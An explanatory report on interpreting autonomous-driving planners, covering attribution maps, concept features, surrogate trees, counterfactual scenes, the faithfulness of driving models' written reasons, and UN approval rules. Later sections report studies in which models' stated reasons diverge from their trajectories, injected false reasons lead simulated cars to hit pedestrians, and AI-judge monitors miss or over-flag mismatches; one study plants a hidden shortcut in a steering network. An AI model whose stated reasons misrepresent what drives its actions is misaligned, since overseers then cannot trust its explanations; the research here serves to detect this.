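In both studies, people had to judge every route that a specification allows. An engineer approving a formula has to do the same, but a person reading the record of one decision has to follow only one trajectory and a few rejected ones, which is probably easier. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of linear temporal logic, participants with some training had to say whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found higher accuracy than in their own study, though some participants again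 had more trouble spotting violations. But people make mistakes even with single trajectories. In Hurley and colleagues' study, 34 per cent of the routes drawn without feedback did not satisfy the specification, although some participants may not have been trying.

Halder and colleagues, who cite both STL studies, reply that in engineering practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data. This addresses the concern about untrained users, but not the finding about overconfident experts. A better reply is that engineers can use tools such as STL Debugger, which *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes. It calculates what a formula means for particular signals and generates examples, so that users can check the formula against what they intended. The researchers found it useful when writing formulas for driving scenarios, even though they had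 a background in logic, but this is a report of their own experience, not a controlled test.

Hurley and colleagues suggest a similar tool that would automatically show people trajectories that barely satisfy a formula. It could supply some of the test scenes that let a lawyer check the line rule without reading its formula.

### When a network makes the proposal

The record for the truck explains the planner's choice because the planner chose by comparing the three options under the rules. In many cars, a neural network instead proposes one trajectory and a safety filter checks it. The filter can record that the lane was blocked, the oncoming road was clear and the pass therefore satisfied the line rule. This record explains why the car was allowed to cross, but not why the network proposed crossing.

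The network may have responded to the stationary truck, as the engineers hoped, or it may have copied the car in front, which had just gone around the truck. The filter's record would be the same in both cases. The record also would not explain why the network proposed the pass after 40 seconds rather than 5, if the filter would have approved it at either time.

In this case, the record shows only part of what would have made the car wait. The filter would have blocked the pass if the oncoming road had not been clear, and engineers can calculate the exact distance. But the network might also have waited if the car in front had waited or if the truck had been a different colour, and the recorded rules cover neither possibility.

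## Explaining the learned parts of a driving system

Engineers have to study the network itself to find out whether it proposed passing the truck because the truck was stationary or because the car in front had just gone around it. They can map which parts of the input influenced the trajectory, search the network for concepts such as "red light", train a simpler model to imitate it, or change the scene and see whether the decision changes.

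### Attribution maps

An attribution method scores each part of the camera images by its influence on the planned trajectory and usually displays the scores as a heat map. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, calculate how much the trajectory would shift if a pixel or an internal value changed slightly. Others hide parts of the images and run the planner again.

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the second kind for planners that use six cameras. The method divides the images into small regions and searches for a set that does well on two tests. The planner should produce nearly the same trajectory when only those regions are visible, and a very different one when they are hidden. A region that does well on only one test can mislead, because hiding almost any large patch may disturb the planner. For the truck, the set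 might consist of the truck's rear and the road beside it. If it contained the car in front instead, engineers would have some evidence that the network was following that car.

The researchers then tested whether they could use the maps to detect bad plans. For three planners on recorded drives, they measured how concentrated each map was within and across the cameras. When they compared a trajectory that would have hit something with one that would not, a score based on these measurements ranked the colliding one as riskier about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 64 per cent for a score based on the number and layout of objects. But each map took between 3 and 21 minutes to compute, so engineers could use the method only after a drive.

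Heat maps are poor at showing absences. Passing the truck is safe partly because no car is coming, but a heat map has no object to highlight to show this. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes a related problem with planners that score trajectories for compliance. The traffic-light score is highest when the scene contains no traffic light, but attribution methods work best on things that are present.

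### Does the map depend on the network?

A program that only traces the edges in a picture will outline the truck and the lane markings, whether or not the planner uses them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for this problem. Engineers replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compare the new maps with the original. If a map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

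In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues ran this check on a network that predicts a steering angle from an image. Their maps mark the pixels that a program altered to change the angle. When all the weights were random, the correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to 0.56, so the maps depend substantially on training, although part of the pattern remains without it. *READ* (2026) tested video models and found that random weights substantially changed the maps from every attribution method, while a control map that always highlighted the centre of the picture kept a correlation of 1.00.

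Passing the check doesn't make a map correct. Safaei and colleagues also used two methods to measure how far a model's evidence shifted between a real scene and its simulated copy. The two measurements agreed well for a model that marks the drivable area, with a correlation of 0.874, but hardly at all for the steering model, with a correlation of 0.128.

### Why attention is weak evidence of cause

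Many planners are transformers, which use attention weights to set how much information they take from each part of the input. Engineers can display these weights as a map with almost no extra work. In the planner described in *VLG-Drive* (2026), the cells along the car's path made up 2.19 per cent of the grid but received 12.89 per cent of the attention on it, which looks like the way a sensible driver would watch the road.

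Attention weights show how much the network takes from each part of the input, but not what information it takes or how later layers use it. Suppose a planner gives a truck a weight of 0.6 and the car in front 0.2. Before weighting, the information from the truck would push the trajectory left by 0.1 units and the information from the car by 2. After weighting, they push it by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units. The car therefore has almost seven times the truck's effect on the trajectory, despite getting a third of the attention. Real networks are even harder to interpret, because earlier layers may have already mixed information about the car into the part of the input that represents the truck.

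*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests whether a transformer planner's attention shows which objects affect its driving. The researchers compared attention with a counterfactual measure of each object's effect in more than 80,000 synthetic scenes. Attention missed some objects that mattered and highlighted others with little or no effect.

A map of the image also leaves out every input that isn't an image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that starts from the car's last four seconds of motion and a route command (left, right or straight). It then adds information from the front camera through attention. The attention weights over the image always add up to 100 per cent, however little the image affects the plan.

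To separate the inputs, the researchers combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two motion histories, and measured what made the planner's internal features vary:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

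About two-thirds of the variation therefore didn't involve the image. The shares would change with a different pair of motion histories, and they measure variation in internal features rather than trajectories. But they show how a planner could continue a pass mainly because the car had already begun to move left, while the planner's attention map highlighted the clear road ahead. An engineer could test for this by keeping the image and replacing the motion history with that of a stationary car.

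### Concepts inside the network

Concept methods examine the network's internal values instead of its input. A single value often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and name it, for example "car ahead".

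A network may represent a concept without using it. To test for both representation and use, Gagvani and colleagues first edited green traffic lights to red while keeping the past motion and route command the same. In the example they show, a small set of features changed sharply and the planned trajectory went from driving on to stopping. They then amplified individual features that responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Many features that respond to a red light therefore do not control braking by themselves.

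For the truck, engineers would look for a feature that is active when a truck is unloading but not when it is waiting in a queue. If they found one, they would switch it off and see whether the planner still proposed to pass. This typically fails because the feature is mislabelled. A feature labelled "unloading truck" may respond to hazard lights instead, in which case it would also be active for a truck in a queue with its hazard lights on.

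### Models trained to name their reasons

Another approach is to train the network to output reasons. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, trained a model that takes one dashcam image and chooses from four actions and 21 reasons, such as "solid line on the left". The part that selects reasons also receives the model's action probabilities, so that it can explain the chosen action. Driving VLAs generate reasons as free text instead of choosing from a list.

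The researchers scored the model with F1, which is 1 when the model gives all the right labels and no wrong ones. It scored 0.710 for actions, 0.551 for reasons and 0.487 for pairs of action and reason, compared with an earlier model's 0.462 for pairs. In one failure, the model gave "no lane on the right" as a reason for turning right. It scored zero on three rare reasons, including "front car turning left", a situation in which German courts forbid crossing the solid line.

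These scores measure how well the reasons agree with human labels, not whether they reflect how the model made its decisions. The researchers also trained a version that received the correct actions from the dataset instead of choosing its own, and its score for reasons rose to 0.607. A model can thus give good reasons for decisions it did not make. The accompanying heat maps are also weak support for the reasons, because the program calculates each map from the actions and the reasons with equal weight, which guarantees some agreement between the map and the reasons.

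### Surrogate trees and fidelity

A surrogate is a simple model, usually a decision tree, that imitates the planner. Engineers record the planner's choices in many situations, train the tree to predict those choices, and read the tree's if-then rules. For the truck, one rule might be "if the vehicle ahead has been stationary for more than 30 seconds and no oncoming car is within 150 metres, cross".

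As with the formulas that imitate signal controllers, the tree's fidelity is the share of test situations in which it chooses the same action as the planner. Suppose engineers test a tree on 10,000 decisions and find a fidelity of 95 per cent:

| Situation | Decisions | Same choice | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopped truck | 9,900 | 9,436 | 95.3% |
| Stopped truck, oncoming lane clear | 80 | 64 | 80% |
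| Stopped truck, oncoming car close | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

In the 20 most dangerous situations, the tree waits but the network pulls out, so someone who read the tree would wrongly conclude that the network always waits for oncoming cars. The tree could disagree with the network in all 20 situations and still have a fidelity of 99.8 per cent. Engineers therefore need to collect enough dangerous situations to measure fidelity on them separately.

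Larger trees can imitate a network more closely but soon become too big for most people to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees 15 levels deep had about 1,800 decision points each. A program can still check a tree of that size.

A tree can agree with the system it imitates on recorded situations and still behave differently over time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that imitated a network balancing a pole on a cart succeeded in all 50 test runs, but it switched the force rapidly back and forth where the network had applied it smoothly. If a tree drives, an early mistake can also lead it into situations the planner never encountered. The training method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds situations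 the tree reaches to the training data.

### Counterfactual scenes

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to a scene that alters the decision. Safaei and colleagues' program adjusts the pixels of an image to minimise

(new output − target output)² + w × average pixel change + λ × roughness

The first term moves the steering angle towards a chosen target, the second keeps the image close to the original, and the third discourages scattered dots. The search takes about a second per image.

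The researchers tested the method on a fault they had planted. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image and to ignore the road. A second copy still used the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch's brightness so that both copies matched the original network's output equally well, so comparing outputs could not reveal the fault. In the faulty copy, the patch received 3.5 times as much of the map as expected from its size, compared with 0.7 times in the other copy. But the patch covered only 4.9 per cent of the image, so about 83 per cent of the faulty copy's map still lay outside the patch that determined its steering angle.

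Pixel changes can be hard to interpret. For the truck, the smallest change might be a faint pattern on its rear doors that no driver would encounter. Gagvani and colleagues instead used an image-editing model to make recognisable changes, though they acknowledge that imperfect edits may distort the result. Other programs change how road users move. *CounterScene* (2026) describes one that finds the road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, then alters that behaviour just enough to make the scene dangerous.

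An engineer could use a simulator to move the oncoming car closer in steps until the network's output changes from crossing to waiting. In the worked example, the filter blocks the pass once the car is more than 25 metres closer. If the network's output is still to cross when the car is 40 metres closer, only the filter is preventing an unlawful pass.

Removing the car in front could likewise show whether the network was following it. If the network then waits, the car mattered. If it still crosses, the car may have mattered anyway, because the stationary truck and the car's example may each have been enough to trigger the pass. In that case, changing only one would have no effect, and the engineer would have to change both to discover that they mattered.

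### Have explanations helped engineers find faults?

Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to find several faults in driving planners. In one planner, removing the rear camera's image left the internal features unchanged, so the camera seemed to contribute nothing. In another, "car ahead" features strongly influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often line up at red lights. A planner that had learned this association might treat a stopped truck as a sign of a red light and keep waiting.

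They also identified three features in the second planner that seemed to lower its scores. Switching them off, without retraining, raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner had scored 0.524 before they inserted the autoencoder, so part of the gain only reversed the drop that the autoencoder had caused. The car kept to the drivable area more often and had fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so a fix like this could leave the car behind the truck for longer.

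The people looking for faults here had built the tool. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) gave explanations to 21 other people, two-thirds of them computer science students, and asked them to find problems in a model that predicts house prices. Weber had corrupted some of the income data and swapped the labels of two inputs. Only two participants found a fault using SHAP, an attribution method, and only one using LIME, which fits a small model to approximate the original near a single prediction. Yet participants generally felt they understood the model.

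The participants were few and inexperienced, and neither tool was made for debugging. Their misplaced confidence is still worrying, and it fits earlier research. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites one study in which engineers used explanation tools mainly for debugging and another in which data scientists often trusted them too much. Neither Weber's study nor Motzkus and Bernhard's compared engineers with and without explanations, so they cannot show how much time the explanations saved or how many faults they prevented.

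### Which method suits which question

| Engineer's question | Method | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the image affected this trajectory? | Attribution | Randomise the weights, and vary the inputs that aren't images |
| Does the network distinguish an unloading truck from one in a queue? | Concepts | Switch the feature off and see whether the plan changes |
| What does the network usually do behind stopped trucks? | Surrogate tree | Measure fidelity separately for dangerous situations |
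| How close must an oncoming car be before the network waits? | Counterfactual scenes | Use realistic changes, and test them in combination |

None of these methods can show that an engineer has found every reason for a decision. If 20 things in a scene could each be present or absent, there are 20 single changes to test but more than a million combinations. The methods also don't trace a bad decision back to the training recordings that led to it, so an engineer who knows that the network follows the car in front still has to work out which training data to change.

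Tests on edited scenes also don't show how the network will behave behind trucks it has never encountered. If it waits in all 500 edited scenes with a close oncoming car, but all of them show a straight, dry road, engineers still won't know what it would do on a bend in fog.

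## Whether a driving model's written reasons explain its actions

Engineers have to do extra work to produce a heat map or a counterfactual scene, but a driving VLA outputs a reason every time it plans. In one recorded scene, NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right "due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Alpamayo models, says such reasoning traces make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable".

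A reasoning trace can be faithful in two ways. The text may influence the trajectory, so that different text would have produced a different trajectory. Or the text and the trajectory may both come from the same internal decision, which the text describes correctly. Researchers test for the first by editing the text and for the second by changing the scene.

### From images to text and trajectory

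NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) documents Alpamayo-R1, the first model in the family, which takes in images from four cameras and the car's recent positions. A vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters generates a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, with 2.3 billion parameters, generates a trajectory of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds. It starts from random numbers and refines them in steps, using internal values that the vision-language model computed for both the images and the text. Information in the images, such as the position of a truck, can therefore affect the trajectory without appearing in the text. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same layout.

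AutoVLA instead puts the text and the trajectory in one sequence, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. After its reasoning, it outputs tokens that each stand for a short movement, predicting them partly from the text. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ORION first answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. Its language model then processes these answers together with the images, and a planner generates the trajectory from the resulting internal values.

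All four models generate the text before the trajectory, so the text can influence the trajectory, but the design does not guarantee that it will. Its influence depends on training, and published accounts of how NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 conflict. Yu and colleagues write that NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make reasons and actions consistent, while Manalu and colleagues write that it used only supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples.

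NVIDIA says the technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports a 37 per cent gain in consistency from reinforcement learning. But NVIDIA's release does not include the weights from that stage. The version that outside researchers can download had only supervised training, so the reported gain does not apply to it.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues treat this as the only difference between the two models. However, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a newer vision-language model and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain every difference in their behaviour.

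### Editing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, edited each model's own text and generated a new trajectory. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. One edit replaced the decision with a wrong one, such as changing a nudge to the left around a stopped truck into a nudge to the right. Other edits negated the decision, swapped in one from another scene, deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

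Any change of wording might disturb the trajectory slightly, so the team also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If a false reason moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the result would be 0.6. For scale, they blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. The table shows each edit's effect as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras, using DriveLM for AutoVLA and ORION and PhysicalAI-AV for the Alpamayo models:

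| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 8% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negated decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| No text | 19% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with false text did, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on PhysicalAI-AV. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three kinds of false decision had a clear effect.

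Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and actions is weak, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. It moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by more than 9 metres, while passing an obstacle on the other side might move it by only 2 or 3. Wrong decisions in the text moved it by 2.1 metres more than paraphrases did. This measure also leaves out direction, so it does not show whether the car moved as the new text described.

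### Injecting reasons to brake

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber measured whether changing a model's written reason changes its planned path in the direction the new reason implies. On an empty road in the CARLA simulator, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reason with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car. The model's planned path over the next 2 seconds became 0.39 metres shorter. A sentence about a pedestrian had a similar effect, and one about accelerating made the path 0.08 metres longer. As a control, they put the model's own text through the same procedure, and the path did not change.

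Small shifts add up because the car keeps replanning. When every trace included the imaginary stationary car, the simulated car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. On another route, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four runs while its traces referred to nonexistent speed bumps and animals. It completed all four runs once the researchers injected the sentence about accelerating.

When a model's text influences its driving, errors in the text can cause crashes. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and injected text saying that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four runs, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the centre. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A model whose actions don't depend on its text avoids this risk, but the text is then less useful as an explanation.

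Alpamayo-R1 responded in the right direction but much more weakly, shortening its path by 0.07 metres for the stationary car. ORION's planned path changed with the text, but not in line with its meaning. On the same urban road, sentences about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made the path slightly longer. One of ORION's own answers shortened it by 0.43 metres over 3 seconds, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres. Filling each answer with 150 repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 3.7 metres.

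Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that written reasons had no influence on the trajectories Alpamayo-1.5 produced. In a real scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they injected reasons for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five trajectories stayed close together, even when the team hid the camera images and the car's past motion. In another model, OpenREAD, the injected reasons had an effect only when the team hid the images.

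### When words and path merely agree

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their trajectories. They selected the traces that stated a move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
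| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. However, a path's sideways endpoint also depends on bends in the road. Yu and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo-1.5's trace described a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved that way, so the direction check would count it as a contradiction. Relative to the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, matching the trace.

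Bends in the road could therefore hide many correct nudges. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that its traces more often described full turns, which are easier to detect. The 46 per cent figure does not prove that Alpamayo-1.5 steers independently of its stated direction. A fairer check would measure each path relative to its lane.

AutoVLA scored high on agreement between its written decisions and its path, but this is poor evidence that the decisions determine the path, because negating them or swapping them for others barely changed it. The agreement could instead come from the driving instruction AutoVLA receives as input. For example, an instruction to turn left could produce both the written decision and the turn.

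Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in ORION. Its stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched its actions 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and distance, even though the meaning of its text did not affect its driving. For Alpamayo-1.5, whose text did affect its driving, agreement fell to 13 per cent at 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane. The researchers attribute such drops to timing, because the car had already slowed to a crawl when its stated intention was still to slow down.

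### Why the findings on Alpamayo-1.5 differ

The contrast between "weak" and "strong" influence arises partly because one team compared its result with the effect of blanking the cameras, while the other used a control that changed nothing. If the sentence about a stationary car makes Alpamayo-1.5 plan slightly harder braking throughout, the loss of distance grows with the square of time, so 0.39 metres after 2 seconds becomes 0.39 × (6.4 / 2)² = 4.0 metres after 6.4 seconds. The wrong decisions in Manalu and colleagues' study moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres over the same period, which is an effect of the same order.

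The simulator may explain some of the remaining gap. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real video, so it probably got less useful information from CARLA's artificial images, which would give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as upper bounds. Their main test roads were also empty, so no real obstacle competed with the injected text.

The type of manoeuvre matters too, because Nguyen and colleagues injected reasons only for changes of speed, while the direction check covers only left and right. Alpamayo-1.5's words could affect how hard it brakes without affecting which way it steers.

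None of this explains why even a reason for emergency braking changed nothing in Chembu and colleagues' test. They used a single scene and describe the result as an existence proof, so it shows that text can have no effect but not that this is usual. The lack of effect is also surprising when the model had neither images nor past motion. A difference in how the teams injected the text might be responsible. Like Manalu and colleagues, however, Chembu and colleagues found that removing Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly changes its path.

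The experiments suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's written reasons have a modest effect on its speed, while the images and past motion determine most of the trajectory. They provide no good evidence that the reasons determine which side of a truck it passes on.

### Whether the reasons fit the scene

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on what the cameras show. They edited the images to remove the object named in a trace, along with visible signs of it such as its shadow, and had the model plan again. They prepared such edits for 425 objects named by AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. None of the new reasons treated the removed object as still present.

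The trajectories did not always change when the written reasons did. When Manalu and colleagues removed the stopped truck from the scene described at the start of this section, Alpamayo-1.5's written reason changed to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right. The model's path stayed about the same, so the truck may not have caused the original nudge. They describe such cases but do not count them.

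A reason can also depend on the images and still be wrong. Annotators working with Yu and colleagues judged 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's traces without using the trajectories. They counted a trace as reliable if the scene supported its claims, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasons justified that manoeuvre. Fifty traces failed, and 43 of those contained claims that the scene did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane.

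The annotators accepted traces about routine driving most often. They accepted 61 of the 75 about keeping to a lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. Passing a stopped truck is closer to changing lanes or overtaking. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

### A monitor that compares text with trajectory

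Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 did not match the trajectory. For example, a trace might call for a complete stop while the trajectory only slows the car. Seven of these 26 trajectories were unsafe (27 per cent), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3 per cent). A mismatch can therefore be a useful warning even if the text did not cause the trajectory.

Yu and colleagues built several monitors to detect mismatches. The simplest looked for set phrases in the text and compared them with labels for the car's movements. It found 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. The others used another AI model, the judge, to score how well the text matched the trajectory.

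When a judge received only raw positions, it often mistook a bend for a sideways manoeuvre. Adding the car's distance from the lane centre, calculated from a detailed map, improved the results of all four judges:

| Judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | – |
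| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Claude Opus 5.5 raised 25 alarms. Of these, 21 correctly identified a mismatch, but only seven concerned unsafe trajectories, so a car that braked at every alarm would usually brake for a harmless plan. Simple safety monitors that did not use the text found at most four of the nine unsafe trajectories.

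Speed is another obstacle, because the driving model can replan ten times a second. Jev 1.14 almost kept up because it outputs probabilities instead of text, but it raised the most false alarms. Waiting for two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of mismatch alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

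The monitor cannot replace a safety filter, because a trajectory can match its reason and still be unsafe. The accuracy tests also left out the 50 unreliable traces, which accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set. In a moving car, no annotator would remove such traces first.

### Training for faithful reasons

Engineers can also try to prevent mismatches during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) first compares Alpamayo versions from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The trajectories often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding better driving does not reliably produce better reasons.

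The team therefore trained a critic, a small vision-language model that judges five links. It checks whether:

- the description fits the scene
- the justification fits the description
- the decision fits the justification
- the trajectory fits the decision
- the trajectory fits the justification

The critic learned from labels by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent. The researchers then used it to train a separate driving model. Leaving out the weights and a reward for correct formatting, the total reward was

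reward = −trajectory error + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

where each c is the critic's probability that a link is consistent. A link with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 points, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. If a model's trace gave an oncoming car as the reason to wait behind the truck but its trajectory pulled out, it would lose points on the last two links.

The results on about 20,000 German driving scenes were:

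| Training | All five links consistent | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Then a reward for accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Then a reward for accuracy and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Adding the consistency reward increased the trajectory error by 3.7 per cent. On American scenes the error rose by 3.0 per cent, although the paper gives the increase as about 5 per cent. Another version, which tested the model with swapped reasons during training, barely improved consistency, which reached 43.9 per cent on the German scenes.

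The gain from the critic may be partly an artefact, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results. A second test used 66 scenes with inserted hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists. The new model gave both a proper reason and a proper trajectory in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three for the model trained only for accuracy. A difference of two scenes is too small to show a real improvement.

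Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could compute a trajectory internally, generate text to fit it, and still pass the critic's check on every link. Editing the trained model's reasons would test more directly whether they affect its driving.

Rewarding consistency may also weaken a model's reasoning about cause and effect. Chembu and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning by asking 13 models questions about driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family Alpamayo builds on, answered 70.6 per cent correctly. The researchers suspect that the consistency reward tied Alpamayo's reasoning too closely to typical driving, but they did not retrain the model to test this.

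### Practical uses for a trace

Occasional errors matter less when the traces are used to label recordings. An engineer could search thousands of hours of video for traces that mention a stopped truck, then watch the clips and discard the wrong ones. NVIDIA promotes its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for automatic labelling. The company describes the Alpamayo family as "teacher models" that run in data centres and that developers can use to train smaller models for cars. The experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 do not show how faithful the traces of those smaller models would be.

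A trace can also suggest which test to run first. If it cites the truck, an engineer can start by testing the same scene without the truck. A wrong trace wastes little effort, because the test still shows whether the truck affects the trajectory.

While the car is driving, other software could check the claims in the trace. If the stated reason for passing the truck is that the oncoming lane is clear, a separate perception system can look for traffic there before the car pulls out. Yu and colleagues' monitor cannot yet do this because it receives no information about other vehicles.

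## What approval authorities ask developers to show

An approval authority has to decide whether a developer may put thousands of vehicles on the road, but it cannot examine every decision those vehicles might make. The newest rules for automated driving therefore require the developer to argue, with evidence, that the whole system is safe. They contain very little about explaining individual decisions.

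### The UN framework

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that covers the EU, Japan and South Korea, among others. Authorities there approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to turn into national law.

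Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. UN News expected this to take about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

As Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation*, a manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the driving system's life. It also has to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the driving system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After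 approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety incidents, and every vehicle carries a data recorder.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore can't earn approval just by showing that its vehicle can get past a stopped truck on a test track. It also has to argue that the results justify confidence in how the vehicle will handle trucks it meets later.

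According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of guidance proposed for the framework, manufacturers explain how they define the benchmark of a competent and careful driver, and no method counts as better than another. One manufacturer might start from data on real drivers and another from a description of correct behaviour. If real drivers often cross a solid line to pass a truck that is only queueing, the first manufacturer might accept a crossing that the second would reject.

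### Traffic law and recorded data under the UN rules

The framework requires an ADS to comply with traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech. How an authority should check this is less settled. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. China's proposed method for testing compliance is more direct. It has 398 evaluation criteria across 12 core driving tasks and combines tests in simulation, at closed sites and on real roads, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

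The recorder comes closest to providing an explanation, but it was designed for another purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed in earlier talks that such recorders should mainly help to monitor safety and show when the system was in control of the vehicle, with settling liability as a secondary use. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?" as questions the data help to answer, but not why the ADS responded that way.

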